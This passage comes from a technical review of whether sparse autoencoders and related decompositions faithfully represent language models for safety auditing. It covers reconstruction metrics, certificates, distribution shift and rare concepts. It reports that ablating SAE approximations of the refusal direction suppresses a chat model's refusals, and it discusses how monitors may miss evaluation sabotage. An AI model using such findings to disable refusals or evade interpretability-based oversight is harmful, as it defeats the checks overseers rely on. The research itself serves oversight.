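| Qwen-Scope, on all activations | 98.8 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Dictionaries for Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 | 1.02 to 1.05 |

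A ratio of 2.1 means that an SAE with a total FVU of 10% misses about 21% of the content. Qwen-Scope's developers excluded extremely large activations from training but didn't publish the cutoff. Its ratio is very high over all activations, but fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded about 0.8% of them at early and middle layers. The dictionary's score is therefore meaningful for ordinary tokens but almost meaningless when computed over every token.

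Units matter too. OpenAI rescales each GPT-2 activation before encoding it, and for one of its dictionaries the ratio is 1.03 after rescaling but 10.9 in the original units. So two variance-explained scores are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of tokens and use the same units. Leaving out the first token cut the dominant component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

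### Running the network on the reconstruction

Content FVU describes the error in the vector better, but it still doesn't show how the error affects the network's output. For a small error, the effect is approximately

change in output ≈ J(x̂ − x)

where J is a matrix of sensitivities, showing how much each output changes with each entry of the activation. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, use this approximation to argue that a low reconstruction error can't guarantee similar predictions, since J may greatly amplify a small error.

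The substitution test measures the effect directly, because the remaining layers run on the reconstruction. But the substitution loss is an average, so it can be zero even when the behaviour changes. Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on one question and 0.2 on another. If substitution swaps the two probabilities, the substitution loss is zero, even though the network now gets a different question right.

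The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the network's probabilities on each input before such differences can cancel:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

P stands for the original probabilities and Q for the probabilities after substitution. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical. In the example, if each question has two possible answers, the divergence is 1.2 bits on each question.

This distinction matters when a reconstruction seems to improve the model. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on activations from several layers of a small Llama model. For each token, they chose the layer whose activation most affected the next-token prediction. With 64 active latents, substituting the reconstructions lowered the model's prediction error by 0.20, giving a "loss recovered" score of 103%, whereas a standard TopK SAE raised it by 0.10.

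Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the SAE discards. When they restored the part of the residual perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction, the prediction error rose by 0.33. Although the model with the SAE predicted text better than the original, its KL divergence from the original was about 4.5 times as high as with the TopK SAE, so it did not behave the same. When they retrained the decoder to match the original model's probabilities more closely, the divergence fell by 80%, but the prediction error rose to 0.07 above the original's.

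They interpret the higher divergence as sharper prediction rather than damage. Their latents do seem useful. In a steering test of five methods, only ScopeSAE's "helpful" and "harmful" latents had the expected effect in all four cases when strengthened or suppressed. But an auditor needs to know about the original model's mistakes, and if the reconstruction corrects one, running the model on the reconstruction will hide it.

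### A certificate with a low bar

A substitution test on a sample of text can give a misleading result by chance. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound that allows for this. They call the network with reconstructed activations a proxy, and use it to limit the original model's risk R, meaning its average loss on new text of the same kind:

R(model) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη

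- ε is the reconstruction-loss gap. It averages the absolute difference in loss on each sequence with and without substitution, so an improvement like ScopeSAE's also counts as a gap.
- η is the probability that a new sequence needs a latent that was never active in a separate calibration text. The proxy can't use such latents.
- Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Multiplying it by η assumes the worst on every sequence that needs an unseen latent.

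The usual loss has no upper limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal first mix the model's probabilities half and half with uniform guessing. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the proxy's loss is 6.206 bits per token and the gap is 0.915. About 0.29% of sequences need an unseen latent, and Δ is about 17 bits, so the penalty is 0.049. The bound is then

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 = 7.170 bits

The model's actual loss is 5.29 bits. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 test sequences raises the bound to 7.92 bits. A stricter version raises it to 13.74 bits because it allows for error in the proxy's loss across every possible set of latents of the same size, not just the set from the calibration text.

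An SAE passes if the strict bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all the tokens in the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all pass at one tested layer with about 2,000 to 5,000 sequences. Results for other layers of Llama-3-8B are less encouraging:

| Layer | Proxy's loss (bits) | Same most likely next token as the model | Bound with unlimited test data (bits) | Can it pass? |
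|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 | No |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 19.32 | No |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | 17.05 | No |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 | Yes |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 10.72 | Yes |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 | Yes |

Early layers did worse partly because their reconstructions were less accurate, and partly because later layers amplified the errors. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal separated these causes by comparing the original and substituted computations a few layers later. Errors from layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two layers, while errors from layers 24 and above hardly grew. This pattern isn't general, since layers differed much less in GPT-2 Small. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also kept only the strongest latents on each token, even for SAEs designed to select latents differently, which may have made some reconstructions worse.

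Beating uniform guessing is a very weak standard for safety, because a model that had learned only how common each token is would meet it. Layer 20 meets it even though the proxy and the original model agree on the most likely next token only 36% of the time, which is too low for the proxy to stand in for the model in a safety test.

A tighter threshold would help, but the bound would still apply only to an average. Suppose a model misbehaves on one sequence in 100,000 and the reconstruction removes that misbehaviour entirely. Even if the loss on that sequence changed by the full 17 bits, ε would rise by only 0.00017 bits. At layer 30, the bound exceeds the model's actual loss by nearly 2 bits, so it couldn't reveal such a small change.

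Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit "faithfulness" to average predictive behaviour, and point out that anyone who only wants to bound the model's loss can get a much tighter result by measuring it directly. The certificate is useful mainly for comparing layers and for ruling out SAEs that fail even this test.

### When the effects of latents don't add up

Overseers may care more about removing or strengthening several latents at once than about replacing a whole activation. The separate changes to the activation add up, but the later layers aren't linear, so the joint effect on the model's output may not equal the sum of the effects each latent has alone.

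Suppose two latents are present and either is enough to make a model refuse a request. An auditor who removed them one at a time would see no change and might conclude that neither matters, but removing both would eliminate the refusal.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how badly addition fails. They take the 16 most active latents on a prompt, remove different subsets and record a behaviour such as the model's preference for the correct verb. Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), is

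SAR = variance the best additive formula leaves unexplained / total variance

where the variance is across subsets. In the refusal example, the four possible outcomes are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the best additive predictions are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25. The average squared error is 0.0625 and the total variance is 0.1875, so the SAR is one third. Adding a term for the pair would reduce it to zero.

On simple tasks, the additive predictions ranked unseen subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 across three models and six behaviours. Including terms for pairs of latents raised this to 0.996. In all 18 settings, the SAE latents also combined more predictably than random rotations of the same 16 contributions. This advantage of SAEs would not appear in reconstruction error or substitution loss, because the rotations leave the reconstructed activation unchanged.

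Addition did much worse when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with combinations of 16 published SAE directions and measured the effect on its response to 1,400 exam questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of directions still left 39%. Testing each direction separately would have given an overseer a poor idea of what a combination would do.

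Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B on three simple behaviours and found that reconstruction quality barely predicted whether effects would add up. They recorded how often the additive formula predicted a change in the wrong direction, and how far the subset it selected fell short of the best one. The correlations between these errors and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) ranged from −0.11 to 0.03. The correlations for SAR were higher, at 0.20 to 0.43, but SAR had an advantage because it was calculated from the same additive predictions as the errors. The experiment also left the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE didn't reconstruct, in place throughout, so a poor reconstruction couldn't disturb the model directly. The results are therefore good evidence that FVU doesn't measure additivity, but they don't show that reconstruction quality is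 irrelevant to behaviour.

Delisle and Tan report that the developers of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, similarly found that better reconstruction at the same sparsity doesn't reliably improve concept detection or the quality of descriptions. But noise in a test's results can hide even a close link with reconstruction. Delisle and Tan also cite Chanin's *Are sparse autoencoder benchmarks reliable?* (2026), which found that several benchmark measures are noisy or fail to track whether an SAE has recovered the true directions. An SAE's rank on such a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how useful it would be for oversight.

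### Explanations that people can add up

Low-rank explanations of image classifiers usually give a person a few concepts and an importance score for each. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that someone should be able to get from these to the classifier's output by simple arithmetic. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the score of each class i as

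ŷᵢ = Σ αᵢₖ zᵢₖ

where zᵢₖ is the strength of that class's concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is its importance for the class. SURF then compares the predictions with the classifier's actual output for every class. One of its two error measures takes half the total absolute difference in the class probabilities, which gives 0 for identical outputs and 1 for no overlap.

Zhang and colleagues used a form of the substitution test for their NMF method, but that test ignores the importance scores. To show this, Kumar and Ahuja built a perfect explanation from the classifier's own final-layer weights, then replaced its importance scores with random numbers. The explanation still scored perfectly on the substitution test, while SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.86.

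They then evaluated existing methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies everyday objects, allowing five concepts per class:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Sparse dictionary | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | A subspace for each concept | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| ICE, by Zhang and colleagues | NMF | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | NMF | 0.878 | 90.6% |
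| CDISCO | SVD | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Most of the methods identify the winning class but misrepresent its probability relative to the other classes. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that this is partly because the NMF and SVD methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts describe other classes' images poorly. The SAE learns concepts from all classes together. Finding more concepts didn't reliably help, and it made some methods worse.

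The test may be unfair to *CRAFT*, whose importance scores are shares of the fluctuation in the output, between 0 and 1. These scores were not intended as weights in a sum, so some of the error may come from using them that way. SURF also works only at a classifier's final layer, where the real computation is a weighted sum, so it can't test earlier layers or most of the language-model activations that SAEs describe.

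*FACE* addresses the underlying problem by including the classifier's predictions when it searches for concepts. In place of ordinary NMF, it minimises

½‖A − ZD‖² + λ KL(p(A) ‖ p(ZD))

while keeping Z and D non-negative. Here p gives the classifier's probabilities, so the added term penalises reconstructions that change its predictions, and λ controls the strength of that penalty. McDougall and colleagues used a similar idea when they trained a few of their SAEs to preserve a language model's predictions.

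A low KL divergence limits how much the probabilities can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute changes sum to at most √(2 × KL), with the divergence in natural-log units. If the divergence for an image is 0.02, the changes sum to at most 0.2, so no class's probability can rise or fall by more than 0.1. Ordinary NMF does not guarantee such a limit. Bhusal and colleagues tested reconstructions on images that a ResNet-34 had originally classified correctly. Accuracy on one class, "train", fell to 40% with *CRAFT*'s reconstructions, while with *FACE* it stayed at 100% for every class they tested.

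*FACE* also reports beating earlier methods at finding concepts that matter to the classifier, as measured by deleting and reinserting concepts. Kumar and Ahuja, whose benchmark didn't include *FACE*, consider deletion tests unreliable because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and the altered activation may be unlike anything the network normally produces.

Even perfect agreement between the predictions wouldn't show which concepts the classifier uses. For images of rabbits, *CRAFT* ranks the head as the most important concept, while *FACE* ranks the fur on the body first. The KL term can help rule out concepts that lose information the classifier needs but, like reconstruction error, it can't distinguish between two sets of concepts that rebuild the same activations.

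## Does the match hold on inputs the decomposition was not fitted to?

Researchers usually check a decomposition on text similar to the text they fitted it to. But the inputs that most concern an overseer are rare, and an attacker may have written them to be unlike anything the developers tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simplified model used to answer questions about a network, and measures its error over a stated distribution of questions. On this view, a claim that a decomposition is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs. Even the certificate with a penalty for unseen latents covers only new text of the same kind.

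PCA shows how a good score can fail to carry over. Let P be the projection onto the components that PCA keeps, and let Σ be the average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over the inputs being tested, with x̄ the mean of the fitting data. Then

average squared residual = tr[(I − P)Σ]

where I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. P depends on the fitting data, while Σ depends on whatever inputs the network meets next. In the earlier example, PCA kept two topic directions, with variances of 9 and 4, and dropped an intent direction with a variance of 0.05, so it missed only 0.4% of the total. Suppose a set of attacks raises the variance along the intent direction to 5 and changes nothing else. The same components now miss 5/18, or 28%. If intent had not varied at all in the fitting data, the original error would have been zero, with no hint of a problem.

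Sparse dictionaries have a similar weakness. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that these dictionaries align with the subspace that is active on the fitting data, and that a change in Σ widens the gap between the explanation and the model. The evidence comes from a toy network and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, on text from other periods and subject areas and adversarial text.

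### Brackets and computer code

The classic demonstration for low-rank methods is *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of a later token's query with an earlier token's key determines how much the later token draws on the earlier one.

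Their first task used strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. A two-layer transformer had to predict closing brackets, which required finding the most recent bracket still open. After training on 200,000 strings, it was perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, and nearly perfect on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, its accuracy was about 75%.

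Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer, which does the matching. They collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, computed their top singular vectors, and replaced every key and query with its projection onto those vectors. In another version, they clustered the keys and queries and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. They left the rest of the network unchanged, so they could compare the simplified model's predictions with the original's on any input.

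A simplified model that kept four of the original's 32 dimensions agreed with it nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns the two often disagreed, even though the original still almost always gave the right answer. The familiar strings were also much shorter, which could have explained the gap, but the gap remained in a separate test on short unfamiliar strings.

The simplified keys and queries mainly preserved whether a token's nesting depth was odd or even. When they led attention to the wrong bracket, it was generally an even number of levels away from the right one. Such a coarse signal can be enough for familiar strings. An analyst would still have had good reasons to trust the simplified version. Plots of the top components showed tokens arranged by nesting depth, which fits an algorithm that people had already written for the task. That algorithm computes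 the depth at each position, then looks for the latest opening bracket at the same depth.

The analyst would therefore have predicted that the model fails on new patterns. With eight dimensions, they would also have predicted failure at depths 11 and 12, where the original model often succeeded. This mistake is dangerous for an overseer, who would underestimate what a model can do in a new situation.

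A simplification can also be more accurate than the original model. Friedman and colleagues tried one that puts all the attention on the highest-scoring key. It matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. This rule isn't fitted to any data, so a better sample could not have fixed the mismatch. Because the simplification matched the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not another, a single such test is weak evidence about the rest.

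The second task was closer to practical use. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java functions, then reduced the keys and queries of one attention head at a time. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the reduced model matched it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

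The gap was largest where the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unseen language. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The gap was smaller for whitespace and Java keywords, which a model can often predict from the characters just before them.

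Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the poorer match on unfamiliar inputs. The fitting sample may lack the relevant variation, in which case adding such inputs to it should close the gap. Or the network may represent some important features so weakly that PCA drops them even when the sample includes them, and more data would then help less. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with easy and hard features make the second explanation plausible.

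These were small models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Later work also suggests that a simplified picture of a model can be useful even if it can't faithfully replace the model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 transformers trained to classify bracket strings. The models fell into groups that followed different rules on unfamiliar strings, and their internal representations of familiar strings predicted which rule a model would follow, even when that rule did not rely on the structure the researchers had found. However, someone overseeing a large commercial model doesn't have hundreds of similar models in which to look for such a correlation, and would have to trust that one found in other models also holds for theirs.

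### Two dictionaries for one chat model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable test on sparse dictionaries in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens, and only the text differed. One used the Pile, a large collection dominated by web pages and documents, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots.

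| Trained on | Tested on | Variance explained | Substitution loss | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 0.39 | 57 |
| Pile | Chat | 75.4% | 0.50 | 75 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.8% | 0.28 | 63 |
| Chat | Pile | 74.2% | 0.62 | 71 |

The Pile SAE and the chat SAE each did worse on the other's kind of text, but the drop of about six points in variance explained looks tolerable. The gap was much larger for the refusal direction, which Kissane and colleagues computed from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. When they reconstructed this direction from each SAE's most relevant latents, they needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

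The top chat latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. Of the two Pile latents most elevated on harmful instructions, one was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other on line breaks in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent references to harm, and was active on words such as "bomb". Removing the chat latent's direction throughout the model suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself, while removing the Pile latent's direction worked less well.

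Kissane and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained on web text rebuild the refusal direction poorly because instructions to do harm are rare there, although text about harm is common. Using one of a limited number of latents for such rare text would barely improve an SAE's overall reconstruction. On Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, SAEs likewise recovered mostly the common directions. In Kissane and colleagues' tests, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat data and the *base* model rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile and the chat model. They had hoped to train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, and now consider that much less likely. But they trained only one SAE on each combination of text and model, all with the older L1 design.

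A broader study found more mixed results. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on six base models, with twice as many latents and five times as much text. Reconstruction was only 7 to 8% worse on chat models and chat data than on the original models and text. It hardly worsened for the Qwen2.5 models, which the researchers attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

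In Gemma 2 2B, the 64 most relevant latents still approximated the refusal direction poorly, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, which captures only 26% of the direction's squared length. Yet removing this approximation from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from nearly 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Adding the approximation made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts.

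Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reuses existing concepts in new situations. If so, what an auditor needs may already be in a general dictionary, but spread over dozens of latents whose old labels don't mention refusal. Galichin and colleagues found those latents by comparing their activity on harmful and harmless prompts, so they too needed examples of the behaviour.

### Fitting the dictionary to the domain

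One remedy is to train the dictionary on the kind of text that matters. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical exam questions and similar material. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than general Gemma Scope dictionaries with the same number of latents. Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions also did less damage to the models' predictions, and a linear function of the activation could predict less of the reconstruction error.

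The medical dictionary's latents were also more specific. One was for infectious mononucleosis and another for taste sensations, while the general dictionary's latents active on the same text included ones for "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". Labels predicted activity well for both dictionaries, so a label score would not have shown which was more useful to a doctor.

O'Neill and colleagues show that a fixed number of latents describes a narrow subject better than a broad one, which is useful if the auditor already knows the subject. Their measurements don't establish their further claim that a domain dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires. They describe no held-out medical text, and the roughly 49 million tokens they used to test the labels came from the same 50-million-token collection as the training data. They also didn't test the dictionaries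 outside medicine.

Specialising also has drawbacks. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) warns that fine-tuning a whole SAE on new text may degrade its existing latents. It instead freezes the general SAE, trains a second one to predict the first one's reconstruction error on the new domain, and adds the two outputs. A dataset can probably be too narrow, too. In the comments on Kissane and colleagues' post, one commenter guesses that an SAE with few concepts to learn would use its spare latents for odd combinations of them.

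### General text first, then safety data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the remedy to safety in reward models, which score a chat model's answers during its training. They first trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on 100 million tokens of general text, then continued training it on two datasets of safety preferences, where each entry pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

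To find the safety latents, they compared each latent's total activity on preferred answers, h⁺, with its activity on rejected ones, h⁻:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C, an average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all latents, prevents a rarely active latent from getting an extreme score. GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring latents for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32.

They tested these latents by using them to select preference pairs, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in only those pairs, and retraining a one-billion-parameter reward model on the altered data. If the latents track safety, they should select the pairs from which the reward model learns most about it, and the swaps should greatly reduce its safety score. The table gives the scores after retraining. The model scored 92.3 when trained on the unaltered data, and a lower score means that the dictionary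 was better at finding the important pairs.

| Pairs swapped | SAE trained on general text only | SAE trained on general text, then safety data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91.1 | 83.1 |
| 1% | 88.1 | 79.7 |
| 2.5% | 85.1 | 78.1 |
| 5% | 73.8 | 71.8 |

The safety data clearly helped when the researchers could change only a few pairs. The advantage almost disappeared when they could change 5% of the pairs, so the general dictionary contained relevant latents but ranked the pairs less precisely. The benefits for *improving* a reward model were less convincing. With the safety data, deleting the pairs that looked least safe raised the score to at most 94.2, compared with 93.5 for the general dictionary and 91.2 to 93.0 for deleting random pairs.

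Besides changing the subject matter, the second stage of training switched to using only the final token of each sentence, often a punctuation mark. Shi, Xie and colleagues later read the latents at the same kind of token, so part of the gain may come from that match. The two datasets used in the second stage also supplied the pairs for choosing latents and for the sabotage test. The experiment therefore shows that safety data helps a dictionary represent harms like those in the data, but it doesn't test kinds of harm that the data lacked.

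### Harms that nobody can sample

Fitting to safety data is worth doing for harms that an auditor can already collect examples of. Kissane and colleagues mention earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who added synthetic text about biological weapons to an SAE's training data. The SAE learned more latents on that subject, and classifiers built on them improved. But the auditor had to know that biological weapons were a concern, and would have no text to add for a new form of deception or a jailbreak that nobody has invented.

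A training method that generalises better from the data it has might help. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes that SAEs do poorly on unfamiliar data because they learn shortcuts, and adds random masking to the training. This improved concept detection on unfamiliar data but somewhat reduced the variance explained. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on SAE latents were more accurate on unfamiliar images than classifiers built on the original activations. This is encouraging for classification but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a latent that helps classify images correctly may still misrepresent how the original network would handle those images.

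To test a dictionary, an auditor would have to hold out whole kinds of harm. A random split isn't enough, because it puts every kind in both the training and test sets. With prompts for ten kinds, the auditor could train the SAE on general text and nine of the kinds, freeze it, and write down which latents should be active and what removing them should do. They would then test those predictions on the tenth kind and on harmless prompts with similar topics and formats, and repeat this with each kind held out in turn.

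They would measure the content error and the KL divergence after substitution on each held-out prompt, because an average could mask failures on a few prompts. Comparing the dictionary with an SAE trained on all ten kinds would show how much worse the dictionary is because the harm couldn't be sampled in advance.

The held-out prompts should also include cases where likely shortcuts fail. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the science of AI, recommends changing the data in ways that preserve the proposed mechanism but remove competing explanations. The refusal latent in the chat dictionary was active mostly at the end of a user's request, so one test would put the harmful request in the middle of a document the model has to summarise.

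Partial success on new inputs is easy to misread. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a combination of latents can detect an unseen concept accurately while covering only part of it. A dictionary might also correctly ignore unfamiliar harmless inputs but fail to recognise an unfamiliar harm.

The auditor can also monitor the size of the residual while the model is in use, without needing labels. In the PCA example, the typical residual would rise from about 0.22 to 2.2 during the attacks, a tenfold increase that should be easy to notice. This check would miss a new harm whose signal is small, or one that the dictionary reconstructs accurately from latents with misleading labels.

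Passing the test with all ten kinds of harm would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26% on new kinds, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. This assumes that each kind is an independent draw from the harms the model will face. Attackers can raise the true rate by looking for kinds of harm unlike the ten.

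## Which safety-relevant concepts are left out, and why

An auditor can see from a large residual that a dictionary has missed something, but not what. PCA drops concepts with low variance. An SAE can spread a concept over many latents, merge it into a more specific concept, or miss it because it is rare or absent from the training data. Even when a concept has its own latent, an auditor who reads only the active latents will miss it if that latent is inactive.

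### What the residual contains

Researchers often call the contents of the residual "dark matter", though Shi and colleagues note that the term covers several different measurements. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted a linear function to predict the residual from the original activation, using published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out activations, the function explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the dictionary. Another linear function explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length. The three researchers summarize these results as about half for the residual and over 90% for its length.

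If a linear function predicts part of the residual, the SAE must be consistently failing to rebuild certain directions. A linear probe could still read the information along those directions from the activation, but the latents don't capture it. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain the predictability. If an SAE only made every reconstruction 10% too short, the residual would be a tenth of the activation and perfectly predictable. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but Engels and colleagues found that the predicted part of the residual had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, and shrinkage alone would make it close to 1.

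The residual's length is predictable, as we would expect if much of the residual consists of concepts that the SAE hasn't learned. Suppose the residual can contain two missing concepts at right angles, one with strength 2 whenever it is present and the other with strength 3. The squared length is 4 if only the weaker concept is present, 9 if only the stronger one is, and 13 if both are. The dot product of the residual with (2, 3) gives exactly these numbers, so a linear function is enough to predict the squared length, which it wouldn't be for arbitrary vectors.

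Engels and colleagues think the part of the SAE's error they couldn't predict comes mostly from the SAE itself, for example from latents with slightly wrong strengths or directions. They trained one new SAE on the predictable part and another on the unpredictable part. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were somewhat harder to describe. These differences are small, so the unpredictable part may contain some missing concepts too.

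Wider dictionaries had smaller residuals, which fits the supporters' expectation that more latents capture more concepts. In the middle layers, nearly all of the reduction came from the predictable part. The unpredictable part hardly changed as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. If that continues at larger sizes, widening the dictionary will never remove it. Shi and colleagues caution that such a limit is extrapolated from the sizes researchers have tried, and doesn't prove that the same limit applies to every other method. Engels and colleagues also tried a slower, more careful search for the best latents on each input, but it lowered the FVU by only 3% to 5% and barely affected the unpredictable part.

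Larger dictionaries also tended to have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. For pairs of SAEs with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues multiplied the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant, and this predicted the larger SAE's errors well. An auditor could therefore use a small dictionary to find the text that a large one will reconstruct poorly. But it also means that scale doesn't specifically fix the worst cases. If a small dictionary has high error on conversations about disabling a monitoring system, a larger one will probably have relatively high error on them too.

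### Rare concepts

Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on five million tokens. A concept that appears once in ten million tokens on average would have about a 61% chance of never appearing in that data.

Most dictionaries see far more text. In the 40 billion tokens behind the GPT-4 dictionary, the concept would appear about 4,000 times, but it would still have almost no influence on training. If it makes up 10% of an activation's squared length when it is present, leaving it out adds

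0.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸

to the average error, as a fraction of the average squared length. Leaving out an equally strong concept that appears once in 100 tokens adds 10⁻³, which is 100,000 times as much. More training text doesn't change this ratio.

A latent for the rare concept might also be mistaken for a faulty one. Even if it tracked the concept perfectly, it would have about a 37% chance of staying inactive for ten million tokens and so counting as dead.

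Templeton and colleagues searched Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for latents matching chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that concepts occurring more often in the training text were more likely to have one. Claude could list all of London's boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-latent dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) note that the dictionaries had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for coffee shops or street intersections.

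Templeton and colleagues suggested that a concept seen once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary with a billion latents. By the same rule, the 12 million live latents in their largest dictionary would cover only concepts that occur at least once in roughly 12 million tokens. Many safety-relevant concepts, such as deception in general, are much more common than that, but a particular way of sabotaging an evaluation may be too rare to be covered.

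### Dictionaries for rare concepts

Muhamed and colleagues adapted a general SAE to one subject instead of training a billion latents. They searched a large collection of text for passages similar to a small seed of relevant text, then continued training the SAE on those passages. For physics, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens to find 13.9 million tokens of web text. At the same sparsity, the adapted SAE did less damage to a small Gemma model's predictions on physics papers than an SAE they had continued training on the whole collection.

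They also checked how many of the words in physics papers were among the ten words that at least one latent promoted most. The adapted SAE covered a much larger share of the rare words, many of them physics terms. This is only a rough measure of coverage, because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

The choice of training text affected how well the improvement carried over. Muhamed and colleagues tested the SAEs on physics papers and on physics instructions with answers. Searching for training text by meaning worked better on both than searching by keyword. Training repeatedly on the seed text itself improved results on the papers but worsened them on the instructions, which suggests that the SAE was learning the seed text's format along with the physics.

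A second experiment used a classifier that had learned the wrong concept. Its training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender to guess the profession. The researchers removed the latents most responsible for this, then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession did worst. They also repeated the test with dictionaries that they had first cut to an eighth of their size:

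| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy after removal | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Adapted to biographies | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, one eighth of the size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Adapted, one eighth of the size | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The original classifier scored 24.4%, so both full-sized dictionaries helped a great deal. The adapted one had a clear advantage at first, but retraining the classifier nearly eliminated it. The advantage remained only for the small dictionaries, where the general one seems to have lacked the latents it needed. Gender is a common concept in ordinary text, so the experiment shows that it helps to match a dictionary to its subject, more than it shows that dictionaries can find rare concepts. The researchers also chose which latents to remove using labelled, balanced data, which an auditor may not have.

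Muhamed and colleagues addressed rarity more directly by changing what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch. They used a tilted loss,

L(t) = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ)]

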